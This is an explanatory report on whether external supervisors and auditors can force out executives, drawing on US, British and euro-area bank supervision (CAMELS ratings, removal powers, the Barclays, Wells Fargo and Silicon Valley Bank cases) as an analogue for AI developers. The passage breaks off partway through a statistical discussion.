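# Whether external oversight can force changes of leadership at AI developers

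## What does it mean for an outsider to force out an executive?

In most companies, the board of directors appoints the chief executive, and only the board can dismiss them. But outsiders also judge how executives run their firms. Supervisors, public authorities that continuously examine firms and can demand changes, grade the management of every US bank. Auditors check companies' accounts and the controls behind them. Executives sometimes leave after a bad grade or audit. Economists have studied, often with data on banks, whether the judgement caused the departure and whether the firm did better afterwards. The same questions arise for AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models, if governments or the companies themselves have outsiders examine them.

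### The ordinary line of dismissal

Shareholders elect the directors, often once a year. The directors choose the chief executive, set the pay and can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, usually without having to prove misconduct, though the contract may require the company to pay compensation. A shareholder who wants a new chief executive has to persuade the directors or help elect different ones. This is slow when thousands of people hold small stakes and each has little reason to study the company. It is nearly impossible when the chief executive holds most of the votes, because he can replace any director who opposes him. At some AI developers, a trust or foundation also helps choose the board.

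Supervisors and auditors stand outside this line because they do not elect directors and the chief executive does not work for them. *Management Turnover, Regulatory Oversight, and Performance* (Palvia, 2008), a study of small American banks, describes two ways a supervisor can still influence a dismissal. The supervisor can give directors information they lacked, or prod them to act on information they already had. In 2001, for instance, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, found poor internal controls at a community bank, and the board fired the chief executive soon afterwards.

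### Supervisor and auditor compared

Bank examiners go through loan files, internal reports and risk systems. According to Palvia, US supervisors typically examined a bank every 12 to 18 months, and went first to the banks they already suspected. An auditor's access is narrower, covering the accounts, the records that support them and the controls meant to keep them accurate. If managers withhold a document, the auditor can refuse to sign off on the accounts, but has no public authority to compel managers to produce it.

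Firms often pay for both government supervision and private audits, but on very different terms. The OCC funds its work with fees from the institutions it supervises, and a poor rating can raise those fees. Coin Insider's *OCC Sets 35% Regulatory Assessment Discount for Stablecoin Reserve Assets From 2027* lists the surcharges for issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens that companies back with reserves, as 50 percent for a less than satisfactory rating and 100 percent for the worst ratings. The institution cannot negotiate the fee or choose a different examiner. A listed company's board, usually through a committee, picks the auditor, agrees the fee and can hire another firm the next year, so an auditor who reaches harsh conclusions risks losing the client.

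The conclusions of auditors and bank supervisors also reach different people. Investors, lenders and journalists can read the audit opinion on a listed company, but only a bank's directors and senior managers learn its supervisory rating, the grade a supervisor gives after an examination. An auditor's criticism can therefore prompt the owners to press the board, while criticism from a supervisor goes directly to the board and usually isn't shared further.

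An auditor cannot order a company to do anything. The most it can do is withhold a clean opinion, report a material weakness (a flaw in financial controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could go undetected) or resign. Supervisors can make demands of increasing severity. Informal agreements, such as memoranda of understanding, are among the mildest, and supervisors keep them private. Formal enforcement actions are more severe, and supervisors generally publish them. The most severe, in banking, is the removal order, which legally requires an executive to leave the firm.

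US bank supervisors have recently made their milder measures harder to use. Under an August 2026 rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention" only for a breach of law or for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. They can raise lesser concerns only as supervisory observations, which a bank need not correct or even bring before its board, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026). An examiner who distrusts a chief executive can therefore demand little without linking that person's conduct to a violation or a financial loss.

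### How bank supervisors grade management

US supervisors rate banks on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS. Capital is the cushion against losses. Asset quality concerns whether borrowers will repay. Management is the supervisor's judgement of the people in charge, earnings is profitability, and liquidity is the bank's ability to meet withdrawals and other bills as they fall due. Sensitivity to market risk, added in a 1996 revision, covers exposure to interest rates and prices. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then use judgement rather than an average to give the bank a composite grade on the same scale. Most banks do well; in Palvia's sample from 1985 to 1994, the median management rating was 2 and the mean 2.33.

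In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the joint body of the US bank supervisors, proposed that the rating system describe failure as "a distinct possibility" for a bank with a composite rating of 4 and "highly probable" for one with a 5, the worst rating. Banks face consequences well before their ratings fall that far. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, a brief from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, lists higher insurance premiums and bans on mergers among them.

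The management rating, the M in the acronym, is the component that matters most for removing executives. In the years Palvia studied, the OCC's definition covered technical competence and leadership, compliance with the law, the ability to plan, internal policies, depth and succession, any tendency towards self-dealing, and willingness to serve the community's banking needs. In the text that the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner reproduces, a 4 means that "replacing or strengthening management or the board may be necessary". The 2026 proposal keeps those words for a 4 and makes replacement or strengthening "likely necessary" at a 5, but neither grade requires anyone to leave.

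How far examiners should rely on such a judgement is disputed. The FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) acknowledged that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated" from ratings, and told examiners to give management special consideration in the composite rating. The Bank Policy Institute objects that a financially strong bank can get a poor management rating simply for disobeying its examiners. Its members have an interest in saying so, but the supervisors' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggests that management was the most influential component, especially in recent years.

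In May, FFIEC (2026) put out for comment a revision that would end the special consideration. The revision would generally reserve a management rating of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of law. It would also drop a factor that bears directly on outside pressure, which is how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. On 4 December, FFIEC (2026) announced a final version with the same emphasis on material risk and recommended that its member agencies adopt it.

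Supervisors keep ratings secret chiefly for fear of bank runs. Depositors who heard that their bank had been downgraded to a 4 would have good reason to withdraw their money, and if enough of them did so, the bank could fail whatever its underlying condition. Palvia notes that the agencies do not release even old ratings, or those of banks that no longer exist. When a bank appealed against a cut in its management rating from 3 to 4, the FDIC's *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* (2024) upheld the downgrade and printed asterisks in place of the bank's name. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some comments on the 2026 proposal ask for composite ratings to be published after 90 or 180 days. For now, shareholders cannot use the ratings because they cannot see them, and economists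 can study them only with a supervisor's help, as Palvia did in the 2008 study, written at the OCC with its data.

### From a failing to a departure

A threat of removal is credible if the executive expects someone to carry it out when the stated condition is met. Five things have to happen for the threat to lead to a lasting removal.

Someone must first detect the executive's failing. Bank supervisors appear to be reasonably good at this. *Grading bank managers*, a study of the M (management) ratings that supervisors give banks, finds that banks with better ratings later had fewer bad loans and failed less often.

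The failing must then be the executive's own, not the result of bad luck or a predecessor's decisions, but boards do not always make this distinction. *Limits to Relative Performance Evaluation* (2008), an OCC working paper on small banks, finds that executives lose their posts more often after weak results caused by an economic downturn. The effect is stronger at better-governed banks. The paper argues that penalising executives in this way can be rational. Even so, a dismissal is poor evidence of personal fault.

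Someone must also have the legal power to act, such as a board with the votes or a supervisor that can order a removal, and must be willing to use it. *Banks and managerial discipline* (Palvia 2011) found that weak supervisory ratings were significantly related to chief executives' departures only at banks with more independent boards. This is what one would expect if supervisors work mainly through directors, since a rating of 4 will have little effect on directors who owe their seats to the person being criticized.

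Finally, the removal has to last. An executive who gives up the title but stays on as chairman or controlling shareholder may still run the firm, and a founder with enough votes can elect a friendlier board and come back.

The worked example in the table uses only invented numbers to show how fast the odds shrink. In the "all cases" column, each step has at least a 50% chance, and most have a much higher one.

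| Step | All cases | Flagrant failing | Subtle failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the failing | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| They attribute it to the executive | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Someone has the power to act | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| That person is willing to act | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The removal lasts | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All five happen | 0.13 if independent, 0.28 in fact | 0.55 | 0.01 |

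The five steps are not independent, because some failings are easier to act on at every stage. If they were, the chance of completing all five would be 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80, or about 13 percent. Suppose instead that half of all failings are flagrant, such as a documented fraud, and half are subtle, such as a slow decay of risk controls, with the chances shown in the last two columns. These chances average to exactly the figures under "all cases", but the overall chance of removal is the average of 55 percent and just under 1 percent, which is 28 percent, more than double the figure for independent steps.

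The probability of removal is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Among cases where someone has detected a failing and attributed it to the executive, 86 percent are flagrant, and the average willingness to act is 79 percent instead of 50. So a long list of steps does not by itself prove that removal is improbable, but it does suggest that removals will cluster in scandals and that quiet mismanagement will mostly go unpunished.

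Dependence between these factors can also lower the odds of removal. A domineering chief executive may be more likely to lead a firm astray, better able to hide it and harder for the directors to confront. The threat of removal would then be weakest at the firms that most need it.

A supervisor may remove few executives whether its threat of removal is very strong or empty, so the number of removals does not measure the strength of the threat. An executive who believes the threat may fix the problem or retire early, and the supervisor then has nobody to remove. Even a modest chance of removal can change an executive's behaviour if the executive has enough to lose.

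None of the five steps concerns the successor. A board can remove the right person and appoint someone worse, or someone from the same team with the same habits, and the search takes time. Palvia argues that if supervisors push executives out over compliance rather than for running the bank badly, there is no particular reason to expect better management afterwards. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that departures follow unfavourable outside judgements, that those judgements cause the departures, and that the firm benefits.

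### Two difficulties with the evidence

Forced turnover is the departure of an executive who would otherwise have stayed, whether the company calls it a dismissal or a resignation. No database records whether the executive would have stayed, and both companies and departing executives prefer to describe departures gently. In two of Palvia's examples, Coast Bank of Florida and Westsound Bank each announced a resignation while supervisors were investigating loan fraud.

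Researchers who study large companies can use press reports and an executive's age to guess whether a departure was forced. Even that information is seldom available for small private banks. Palvia's main measure counts a change in any of the top three officers for any reason, including retirement and death, and at banks with fewer than three senior officers it also counts an extra appointment. By that measure, 8.5 percent of banks had a change in a given quarter, which would compound to about 30 percent a year if the quarters were independent. Most of those changes may have had nothing to do with pressure from anyone. If the irrelevant departures are random, they only make the estimates less precise. But if executives who sense trouble leave before the examiners arrive, the figures will miss some departures that supervision caused.

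The other difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A bank's profit in any year reflects both its lasting qualities and that year's luck. Boards and supervisors tend to act after the worst years, when luck has usually been bad and is likely to improve.

Suppose a bank earns 1 percent on its assets in the long run, and on average half of any deviation from that level carries over into the next year. After a year at −1 percent, its expected return is 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0 percent, an improvement of one percentage point with the same people in charge. If the board had replaced the chief executive in the bad year, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed all of that improvement to the successor. The OCC's finding on downturns makes the problem worse, because executives appointed during a recession also benefit from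 the recovery.

Failures distort the comparison in the same direction. Banks that collapse under a new chief executive drop out of the data, which makes the average result of the remaining banks look better. A fairer test compares banks that replaced their executives with banks that had an equally bad year and kept them. This test is still imperfect, because directors and supervisors choose whom to replace and may know things about a bank's prospects that don't appear in its accounts.

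## By what means do regulators remove executives, and how often?

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the euro area can force a bank executive out by legal order, but they seldom do this to the head of a large bank. In the best-known cases, the chief executive resigned or retired after regulators penalised the bank, limited its business or told the directors that they had lost confidence in the person running it.

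### The legal powers of US supervisors

Four provisions of US banking law affect who runs a bank. Congress wrote them to address different problems, so what a supervisor must show varies widely among them.

| Section of title 12 | When a supervisor can use it | What it can do about executives |
|---|---|---|
| 1818(e) | A person's misconduct did harm or brought gain, and the person was culpable | Remove the person and ban them from banking |
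| 1831o | The bank's capital has fallen too low | Make the bank dismiss senior officers or elect a new board |
| 1831i | The bank is short of capital or otherwise troubled | Veto a new director or senior officer |
| 1818(b) | The bank or a person has broken the law or followed an unsafe practice | Restrict the bank's growth, or make it hire qualified officers |

The removal power in section 1818(e) of the U.S. Code has the gravest consequences and the hardest tests. It covers directors, officers and ordinary employees, as well as controlling shareholders and some contractors. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a chapter of the agency's enforcement manual, divides what the supervisor must prove into three parts:

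- Misconduct. The person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the supervisor, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty (the duty to put the bank's interests before one's own).
- Effect. The bank lost money or probably will, or suffered some other damage, or the conduct could have harmed depositors, or the person profited from it.
- Culpability. The person was dishonest, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the safety of the bank.

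The culpability requirement protects an executive who is merely bad at the job. Suppose a chief executive expands lending too fast, loses money and changes course when examiners object. The lending may well count as an unsafe practice, and the loss would meet the effect requirement, but without dishonesty or disregard the supervisor has no case. The case would be much stronger if the executive had kept lending this way despite several warnings. According to the FDIC, willful disregard generally means acting deliberately despite knowing of abnormal risks, and continuing disregard means repeating the conduct when those risks are obvious. Its staff are to consider, among other things, whether the person ignored warnings from outside auditors or regulators. An examiner's criticism can therefore become evidence years later, even if it had no effect at the time.

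The supervisor starts by serving a notice that states the facts and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. It must show that its charges are more likely true than not. An executive who fails to appear counts as having consented. A contested order takes effect 30 days after service, which leaves time to go to court, and an order by consent can take effect at once. If the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, the supervisor can suspend the executive immediately. The suspension lasts until the case ends unless a court blocks it.

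An executive under a removal order cannot work at any other insured bank or credit union, or at the agencies that regulate them, unless the supervisors later relax the ban in writing. The U.S. Code also forbids the person to vote for a bank director. This matters most when the executive is the controlling shareholder, who could otherwise lose the job and still vote on who runs the bank's board. If the executive resigns first, the supervisor can still bring a case up to six years after the departure.

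The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* lets a supervisor remove a bank's leaders because its capital is too low, regardless of anyone's conduct. The supervisor can order a new election for the board, or make the bank dismiss any director or senior officer who had held the post for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. The time limit exempts managers recently hired to rescue the bank. The power applies in full to a "significantly undercapitalized" bank, for example one whose leverage ratio (core capital as a share of total assets) is below 3 percent. A supervisor can also use it at a bank below 4 percent if the bank has not produced or followed an acceptable recovery plan, or if the supervisor judges a dismissal necessary.

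The regulator does not have to show that the dismissed officer did anything wrong. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) gives the example of an executive who has been unable to restore the bank's capital. The agency can order the bank to dismiss that executive so that it can hire someone better qualified. The bank gets at least 14 days to respond to the proposed order. The officer then has ten days to ask for reinstatement, and must show that staying on would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover. The burden of proof therefore falls largely on the executive, whereas in a removal case it lies with the supervisor. But the penalty is lighter, because by statute such a dismissal does not count as a removal under section 1818, and it carries no ban from the industry.

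The drawback of capital thresholds is that they take effect late, because capital falls only after losses reach the accounts, which can be years after the decisions that caused them. A bank can also fail without crossing the thresholds if its depositors leave fast enough.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831i* requires a troubled bank to give its supervisor 30 days' notice before it appoints a director or senior officer, and gives the supervisor up to 90 days to refuse. The supervisor must refuse if the candidate's competence, experience, character or integrity suggests that the appointment would be against the interests of depositors or the public. The supervisor cannot use this veto against a sitting chief executive, but can use it to stop a board from replacing a discredited one with a close associate.

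Section 1818(b), which governs cease-and-desist orders, is the strongest link between a bank's management rating and its chief executive's position. If a bank gets a less than satisfactory management rating and does not correct the problem, the supervisor may treat that failure itself as an unsafe practice. It can then, without proving dishonesty, issue an order that restricts the bank's growth, limits what a named executive may do, or requires the bank to employ qualified officers whom the supervisor approves. The order does not remove the chief executive, but it can make keeping that person expensive for shareholders.

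### Powers in Britain and the euro area

British law puts more weight on approval before appointment. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, nobody may take up a top post at a bank until the regulators have approved them as fit and proper. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and if the bank breaks a rule in an area assigned to a manager, the regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators can also attach conditions to an approval, withdraw it from a manager who is no longer fit and proper, or ban a person from the industry.

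The written statements give British regulators a starting point, because they name the person responsible. American supervisors acting under section 1818(e) have to work out who at the bank did what. The FDIC warns its staff that a job title alone does not establish culpability, since an officer may have written the analysis of a bad loan but had no say over what the board saw.

The first chief executive whom British regulators penalised under the Senior Managers Regime, Jes Staley of Barclays, kept his job. In May 2018 they fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but did not withdraw his approval to run the bank. He left on 1 November 2021, after the board acted on the regulators' preliminary conclusions about how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays had received those conclusions three days earlier. The Financial Conduct Authority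 announced a ban in October 2023, and a tribunal upheld it in June 2025, more than three and a half years after he left.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, runs a similar fit-and-proper test. The test covers reputation, knowledge, experience, conflicts of interest and whether the person has enough time for the post. The ECB's founding regulation lets it remove a member of a bank's management body at any time if that person no longer meets the requirements. It does not have to prove dishonesty or loss, so on paper its power is broader than the American one. But the ECB applies the test through national laws, which differ on points such as whether the check must come before or after the person starts work.

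When a bank's condition deteriorates, the ECB can also require new management or install temporary administrators. It installed three administrators at Banca Carige, an Italian lender, in January 2019, after most of the board had resigned. Two of them were the bank's outgoing chairman and chief executive, so a supervisor may want to replace a board but keep the people who run the bank.

### How often supervisors use these powers

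The OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* (2025) lists 40 removal or prohibition orders for fiscal year 2025, compared with 25 formal actions against banks themselves. It lists no prompt corrective action directives, the instrument that section 1831o provides. A year earlier the agency supervised 1,040 institutions, according to regreport.info's *OCC annual report notes sound banking system* (2024). The 40 orders therefore amount to about one a year for every 26 institutions.

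This figure overstates how often the OCC removes executives, for two reasons. The power covers everyone who works at a bank, including tellers, and many of the orders bar people who have already left. The FDIC's monthly lists suggest that its bans also reach lower-level staff. In October 2025 the FDIC (2025) issued five orders that included a ban, four of them against people at Truist, a large bank in North Carolina. The list gives no job titles, but the four were probably not top managers, since banning four of a large bank's top managers at once would have attracted attention. In February 2026 the FDIC (2026) reported a single prohibition order.

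At the small national banks in Palvia's study, roughly 30 percent a year had a change among their top three officers. Even if every one of the OCC's 40 orders had removed a sitting top officer at a different bank, which is implausible, the resulting rate would have been only about an eighth as high. This ratio is rough because the periods are decades apart and the banks differ in size, but no reasonable correction would make formal orders a common cause of turnover among top officers.

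Palvia calls ordered removals "rare events" but gives no count. Palvia also tested whether formal actions of any kind, including cease-and-desist orders and fines, explained the link between poor ratings and departures. Accounting for them made no material difference, so if supervisors do cause departures at small banks, they must do it mostly without formal actions.

Counts of orders can also miss forced departures, because one record may list as a voluntary exit what another lists as a regulator's order. Coast Bank of Florida, for example, announced its chief executive's resignation, but Palvia cites a newspaper article whose headline describes the bank as "Ordered to Fire its CEO".

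### Barclays, 2012

On 27 June 2012 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, fined Barclays £59.5 million for its part in manipulating LIBOR, an interest rate that banks around the world used to price loans and derivatives. American authorities imposed larger penalties the same day. Barclays' chief executive, Bob Diamond, had previously run its investment bank, where much of the misconduct took place.

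In February Andrew Bailey, a senior supervisor at the FSA, had attended a Barclays board meeting and raised concerns about the tone set by the bank's leaders. In April the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, had written to the chairman of Barclays, Marcus Agius, about the bank's habit of pushing regulatory limits. Diamond stayed in his post after both warnings.

Two days after the fine, Turner told Agius that the board needed to consider whether Diamond was the right person to lead the changes the bank needed. The directors did not remove Diamond, and on Monday 2 July Agius announced his own resignation instead. That evening Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, called in Agius and another senior director, Michael Rake, and told them that Diamond no longer had the support of his regulators. They went to see Diamond that night, and Barclays announced his resignation the next morning,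 six days after the fine.

King had no legal power to dismiss Diamond. The Bank of England was not yet responsible for supervising individual banks, and King later told Parliament that the decision had been for the board. The FSA had formal powers over Diamond, including withdrawing its approval of him, but did not use them. If the directors kept Diamond, however, the bank would be run by a man its regulators no longer trusted, and it needed their consent for a great many things.

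King, Turner and Agius all described these conversations to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that month, so the causal link is unusually well documented. Leading politicians had also condemned Barclays, and Diamond himself said that outside pressure was damaging the bank. But the board had already withstood several days of public criticism, and it changed course within hours of hearing from King.

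### Wells Fargo, 2016 to 2025

Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, lost two chief executives in a scandal over its sales practices, but no regulator publicly asked either of them to leave.

On 8 September 2016 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city attorney of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million against Wells Fargo, because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. John Stumpf, the chief executive, testified before committees of both houses of Congress that month and met a furious reception. He retired on 12 October, 34 days after the penalties were announced. The regulators' findings began the crisis, but the hearings, the press and the fall in the share price also put pressure on the board. That these pressures influenced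 his exit is inferred from the sequence of events.

Tim Sloan, who had worked at the bank for nearly thirty years, took over. In November 2016 the OCC tightened its terms and required the bank to seek approval before appointing new directors or senior executives, a restriction of the kind section 1831i provides for. Because Sloan was already in office, the requirement applied to the choice of his eventual successor but not to his own appointment.

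The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, went much further on 2 February 2018. Acting under section 1818(b), it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the company improved its governance and risk controls. It announced at the same time that Wells Fargo would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, so the regulator's part in those changes is on the public record. It also sent letters criticising the board's oversight to the current directors, Stumpf and a former lead director.

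Tim Sloan stayed on as chief executive of Wells Fargo for almost fourteen months under the Federal Reserve's cap on the bank's assets. On 12 March 2019, the day he testified before a House committee, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made an unusual public statement that it remained disappointed with the bank's performance under its orders. Sloan stepped down sixteen days later, saying that attention to him had become a distraction. The timing and the cost of the cap make regulatory pressure a likely cause, but members of Congress had also been calling for him to go, and the board might reasonably have wanted an outsider anyway.

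The formal penalties came last. In January 2020, more than three years after Stumpf retired, the OCC announced that he had agreed to a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine. It could still act because a supervisor has six years from a person's departure to bring a case. The OCC's *2025 News Releases* (2025) records penalties against three more former executives on 14 January 2025, over eight years after the scandal became public. These orders may deter other executives, but they did not remove anyone from Wells Fargo.

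The Federal Reserve lifted the growth cap on 3 June 2025, after more than seven years. Charles Scharf, whom the board had recruited from outside to succeed Sloan, had by then been chief executive for over five and a half years. The bank had to improve its controls before the cap could be lifted, and changing the chief executive did not meet that condition. One advantage of restricting the firm was that the Federal Reserve had more leverage after Sloan left than it would have had if it had only demanded his resignation.

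### Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and took their deposits, most of which were above the deposit insurance limit. It grew very fast in 2020 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In August 2022 the Federal Reserve cut the bank's management rating from 2 to 3, meaning less than satisfactory, after its supervisors found weaknesses in the board's oversight of risk and in the bank's risk management.

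Greg Becker, chief executive since 2011, stayed in his post, as did the chief financial officer. The chief risk officer did leave in 2022, and the bank then had none for about eight months. On 9 March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed on 10 March, seven months after the downgrade. Becker lost his job when the FDIC took over.

The Federal Reserve had legal powers to act against the bank. It could have used an uncorrected poor management rating to support an order under section 1818(b), like the one it had imposed on Wells Fargo. It could not have ordered a dismissal under section 1831o, because the bank's reported capital stayed comfortably above the thresholds until the end. Removing an executive under section 1818(e) would have required proof of dishonesty or of disregard for the bank's safety, which would have been hard to assemble in a few months.

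The Federal Reserve concluded in its April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff had planned to follow the downgrade of its supervisory rating with an informal memorandum of understanding but had not finished it. The criticism that reached the directors was about processes, and they could respond by promising better ones. Because the rating was confidential, no shareholder, journalist or member of Congress could ask why the same people were still in charge.

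### Why supervisors delay

Inquiries into the bank failures of March 2023 commonly pointed to slow intervention by supervisors. *Act early or pay later* (Balan, Restoy and Zamil, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, examines how supervisors in eight jurisdictions decide when to intervene. It draws on public documents, official investigations and interviews with senior supervisors.

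Much of the difficulty, in their account, is that a bank can be badly run long before its finances suffer. Nearly all trouble at banks starts as what they call a qualitative weakness, such as a passive board, poor risk management or a business model that cannot last, and favourable markets can hide it for years. Meanwhile the bank may report excellent profits and meet every capital requirement, so a supervisor who wants its management changed has little evidence beyond professional judgement. By the time the figures support the case, it may be too late for new management to help.

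Someone at the agency has to answer for mistaken judgements, and Balan and colleagues argue that examiners will hesitate to use their judgement if the agency's leaders will not accept the risk of mistakes. If a supervisor forces out a competent chief executive, the bank, its lawyers and perhaps sympathetic legislators will complain at once, whereas leaving a poor one in place may cause no trouble for years, and the bank may recover through luck. An examiner thinking about the next few months will therefore usually find it safer to write another letter to the bank than to seek a removal.

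Some agencies are also poorly equipped to resist pressure. The paper cites an International Monetary Fund review of 45 countries between 2012 and 2021, which found that supervisors in over 80 percent of the jurisdictions lacked sufficient operational independence. More than half of the jurisdictions had given supervisors several mandates, which can conflict with keeping banks safe. The review also found too few staff, too few powers and inadequate legal protection for supervisors, who may fear being sued by the people they try to remove.

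Procedure also affects how often supervisors remove executives. Supervisors often begin with informal persuasion ("moral suasion") and try to keep a constructive relationship with the bank, which is sensible when managers are willing to fix problems. But without clear rules on when to escalate, different teams treat similar banks differently, and findings can stay open for a long time because an examiner who set no deadline has no clear point at which to act.

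The direct financial effect on the bank does little to explain the delay. Balan and colleagues chart supervisory measures by severity and by financial impact, and the two mostly rise together, from extra reporting up to limits on business. Removing senior managers or directors is the notable exception, because it is severe but has little direct effect on the bank's finances. On this measure alone, a supervisor worried about weakening a fragile bank should prefer a change of management to a growth cap. But a sudden dismissal may also harm the bank indirectly, because depositors may read it as a sign that something is badly wrong and the bank may have nobody ready to take over.

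One proposed remedy is for supervisors to let the governance rating guide the overall rating, or let the weakest component set it, so that strong profits cannot mask poor management. The FFIEC's revision instead gives governance less influence over the overall rating. Another proposal is for supervisors to adopt set procedures for escalation. Regimes that make named individuals accountable, as the British one does, can also make it easier to act against senior people.

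The paper is good evidence of how supervisors explain their own hesitation, but much weaker evidence that earlier action would have worked, because it does not compare banks where supervisors forced an early change with similar banks where they waited. Fairness also requires some delay. An examiner's low opinion of a manager is sometimes just an opinion, and the tests in section 1818(e) take time to meet because Congress did not want an official to be able to end a career on a hunch.

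### What separates the cases

Barclays and Silicon Valley Bank differ most clearly in what regulators told the directors. Regulators told Barclays' directors that they had lost confidence in a particular person, whereas at Silicon Valley Bank they listed faults in governance and risk management and left the directors to decide whether the chief executive was part of the problem. The Barclays case suggests that the message must be blunt as well as personal, since Turner's milder version on the Friday had not been enough.

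The cases also differ in how much publicity they received. The authorities had announced penalties against Barclays and Wells Fargo before Diamond, Stumpf and Sloan left, and legislators then questioned the banks' leaders in public. Directors who kept the chief executive had to defend that choice to shareholders and the press, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's directors faced no such scrutiny. The effect of publicity alone is hard to judge because in these cases it always accompanied a regulator's displeasure.

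The regulator also needs to control something that the board wants and cannot get elsewhere. At Wells Fargo this was permission to grow, and the cost of going without it mounted every quarter. At Barclays it was the authorities' goodwill, which is less definite but still something every large bank needs. Neither bank had a controlling shareholder to protect the chief executive. If a company has one, speaking to the directors may not work, and the regulator would need an order that also suspends the shareholder's votes.

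These conditions should be treated as hypotheses because they come from a handful of famous cases. Supervisors' ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which banks kept their leaders after supervisors complained and then did well, or which chief executives left quietly after a private conversation. Statistical studies of ratings and turnover can include some of these banks, though Palvia's covers only small ones.

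How long a removal takes also matters, even when everything else is in place. Diamond left within a week of the fine, but Sloan stayed for almost fourteen months under an asset cap, one of the harshest restrictions the Federal Reserve has ever placed on a large bank. If the Federal Reserve had imposed the same cap on Silicon Valley Bank on the day of the downgrade, and the board had taken as long to act, Becker would have left in October 2023, seven months after the bank failed.

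## Do poor supervisory ratings lead to executives being replaced?

At small American banks, senior officers leave more often after supervisors lower their rating of a bank's management. The most detailed evidence, which covers the decade to 1994, shows a modest association that persists after adjusting for profits and bad loans. Supervisors probably cause some of the extra departures, but it is hard to separate their influence from what directors would have done anyway.

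### Three thousand small banks

Palvia's study for the OCC, first issued in 2008 and revised in 2010, follows about 3,000 nationally chartered banks from 1985 to 1994, with more than 74,000 quarterly observations. The banks had average assets of about $35 million. None had more than $100 million, because only banks within that limit had to report changes among their senior officers, and only between 1984 and 1994. Palvia also excluded banks whose parent company owned more than one, since their executives might hold posts at more than one level or answer to the parent company's board.

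Palvia expected supervisors to make the most visible difference at banks like these, where no stock market investors monitor the managers and the board may be weak. If that is right, the results will overstate how much a poor rating raises the chance that a large listed bank replaces its head.

On average, 8.5 percent of banks changed at least one of their top three officers each quarter, and the share was far higher among unprofitable banks. The table divides the sample into four equal groups by return on assets. The turnover rates are calculated from Palvia's counts, and a higher management rating means a worse assessment.

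| Return on assets | Share with a change in the quarter | Mean management rating, with a change | Mean management rating, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of banks | 15.5% | 3.04 | 2.75 |
| Second quarter | 7.9% | 2.48 | 2.29 |
| Third quarter | 5.6% | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Highest quarter | 5.2% | 2.32 | 2.07 |

In every profitability group, the banks that changed an officer had worse management ratings than the banks that did not. Low profits therefore cannot fully explain why poorly rated managers leave more often. The gap is almost as wide among the most profitable banks as among the least profitable, so poor ratings seem to be associated with departures even where directors have little reason to complain about financial results.

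### From ratings to probabilities

Profit is only one of the things that might produce both a bad grade and a departure. To allow for others, Palvia uses a logit model, which relates the odds of an event to several factors at once. If p is the probability that a bank changes a top officer in a quarter, the odds are p / (1 − p). A probability of 8.5 percent means odds of 0.085 / 0.915, or about 0.093. With the coefficients rounded, the model is:

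log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.25 × management rating + 0.14 × latest change in rating + 0.13 × recent examination + controls + bank effect + quarter effect

The ratings and financial figures come from the quarter before, so a departure cannot affect them. The controls include profitability, overdue loans, capital, liquidity, size and growth. They also cover reasons for a departure unrelated to bad management, such as a recent merger, a new owner, or officer changes at many other banks in the local market.

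The bank effect gives each bank its own baseline, so the model tests whether a given bank changes officers more often when its rating is worse. A bank in a remote town, for example, may constantly lose officers because few people want to live there, and it may also have poor ratings. Without the bank effect, the model would count this as evidence that poor ratings go with departures. Banks with no officer changes in the whole period drop out, which leaves about 58,000 observations. Versions that keep those banks give similar results.

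Because the model works with logarithms, each factor multiplies the odds instead of adding to them, and raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier, or odds ratio. Palvia reports these three:
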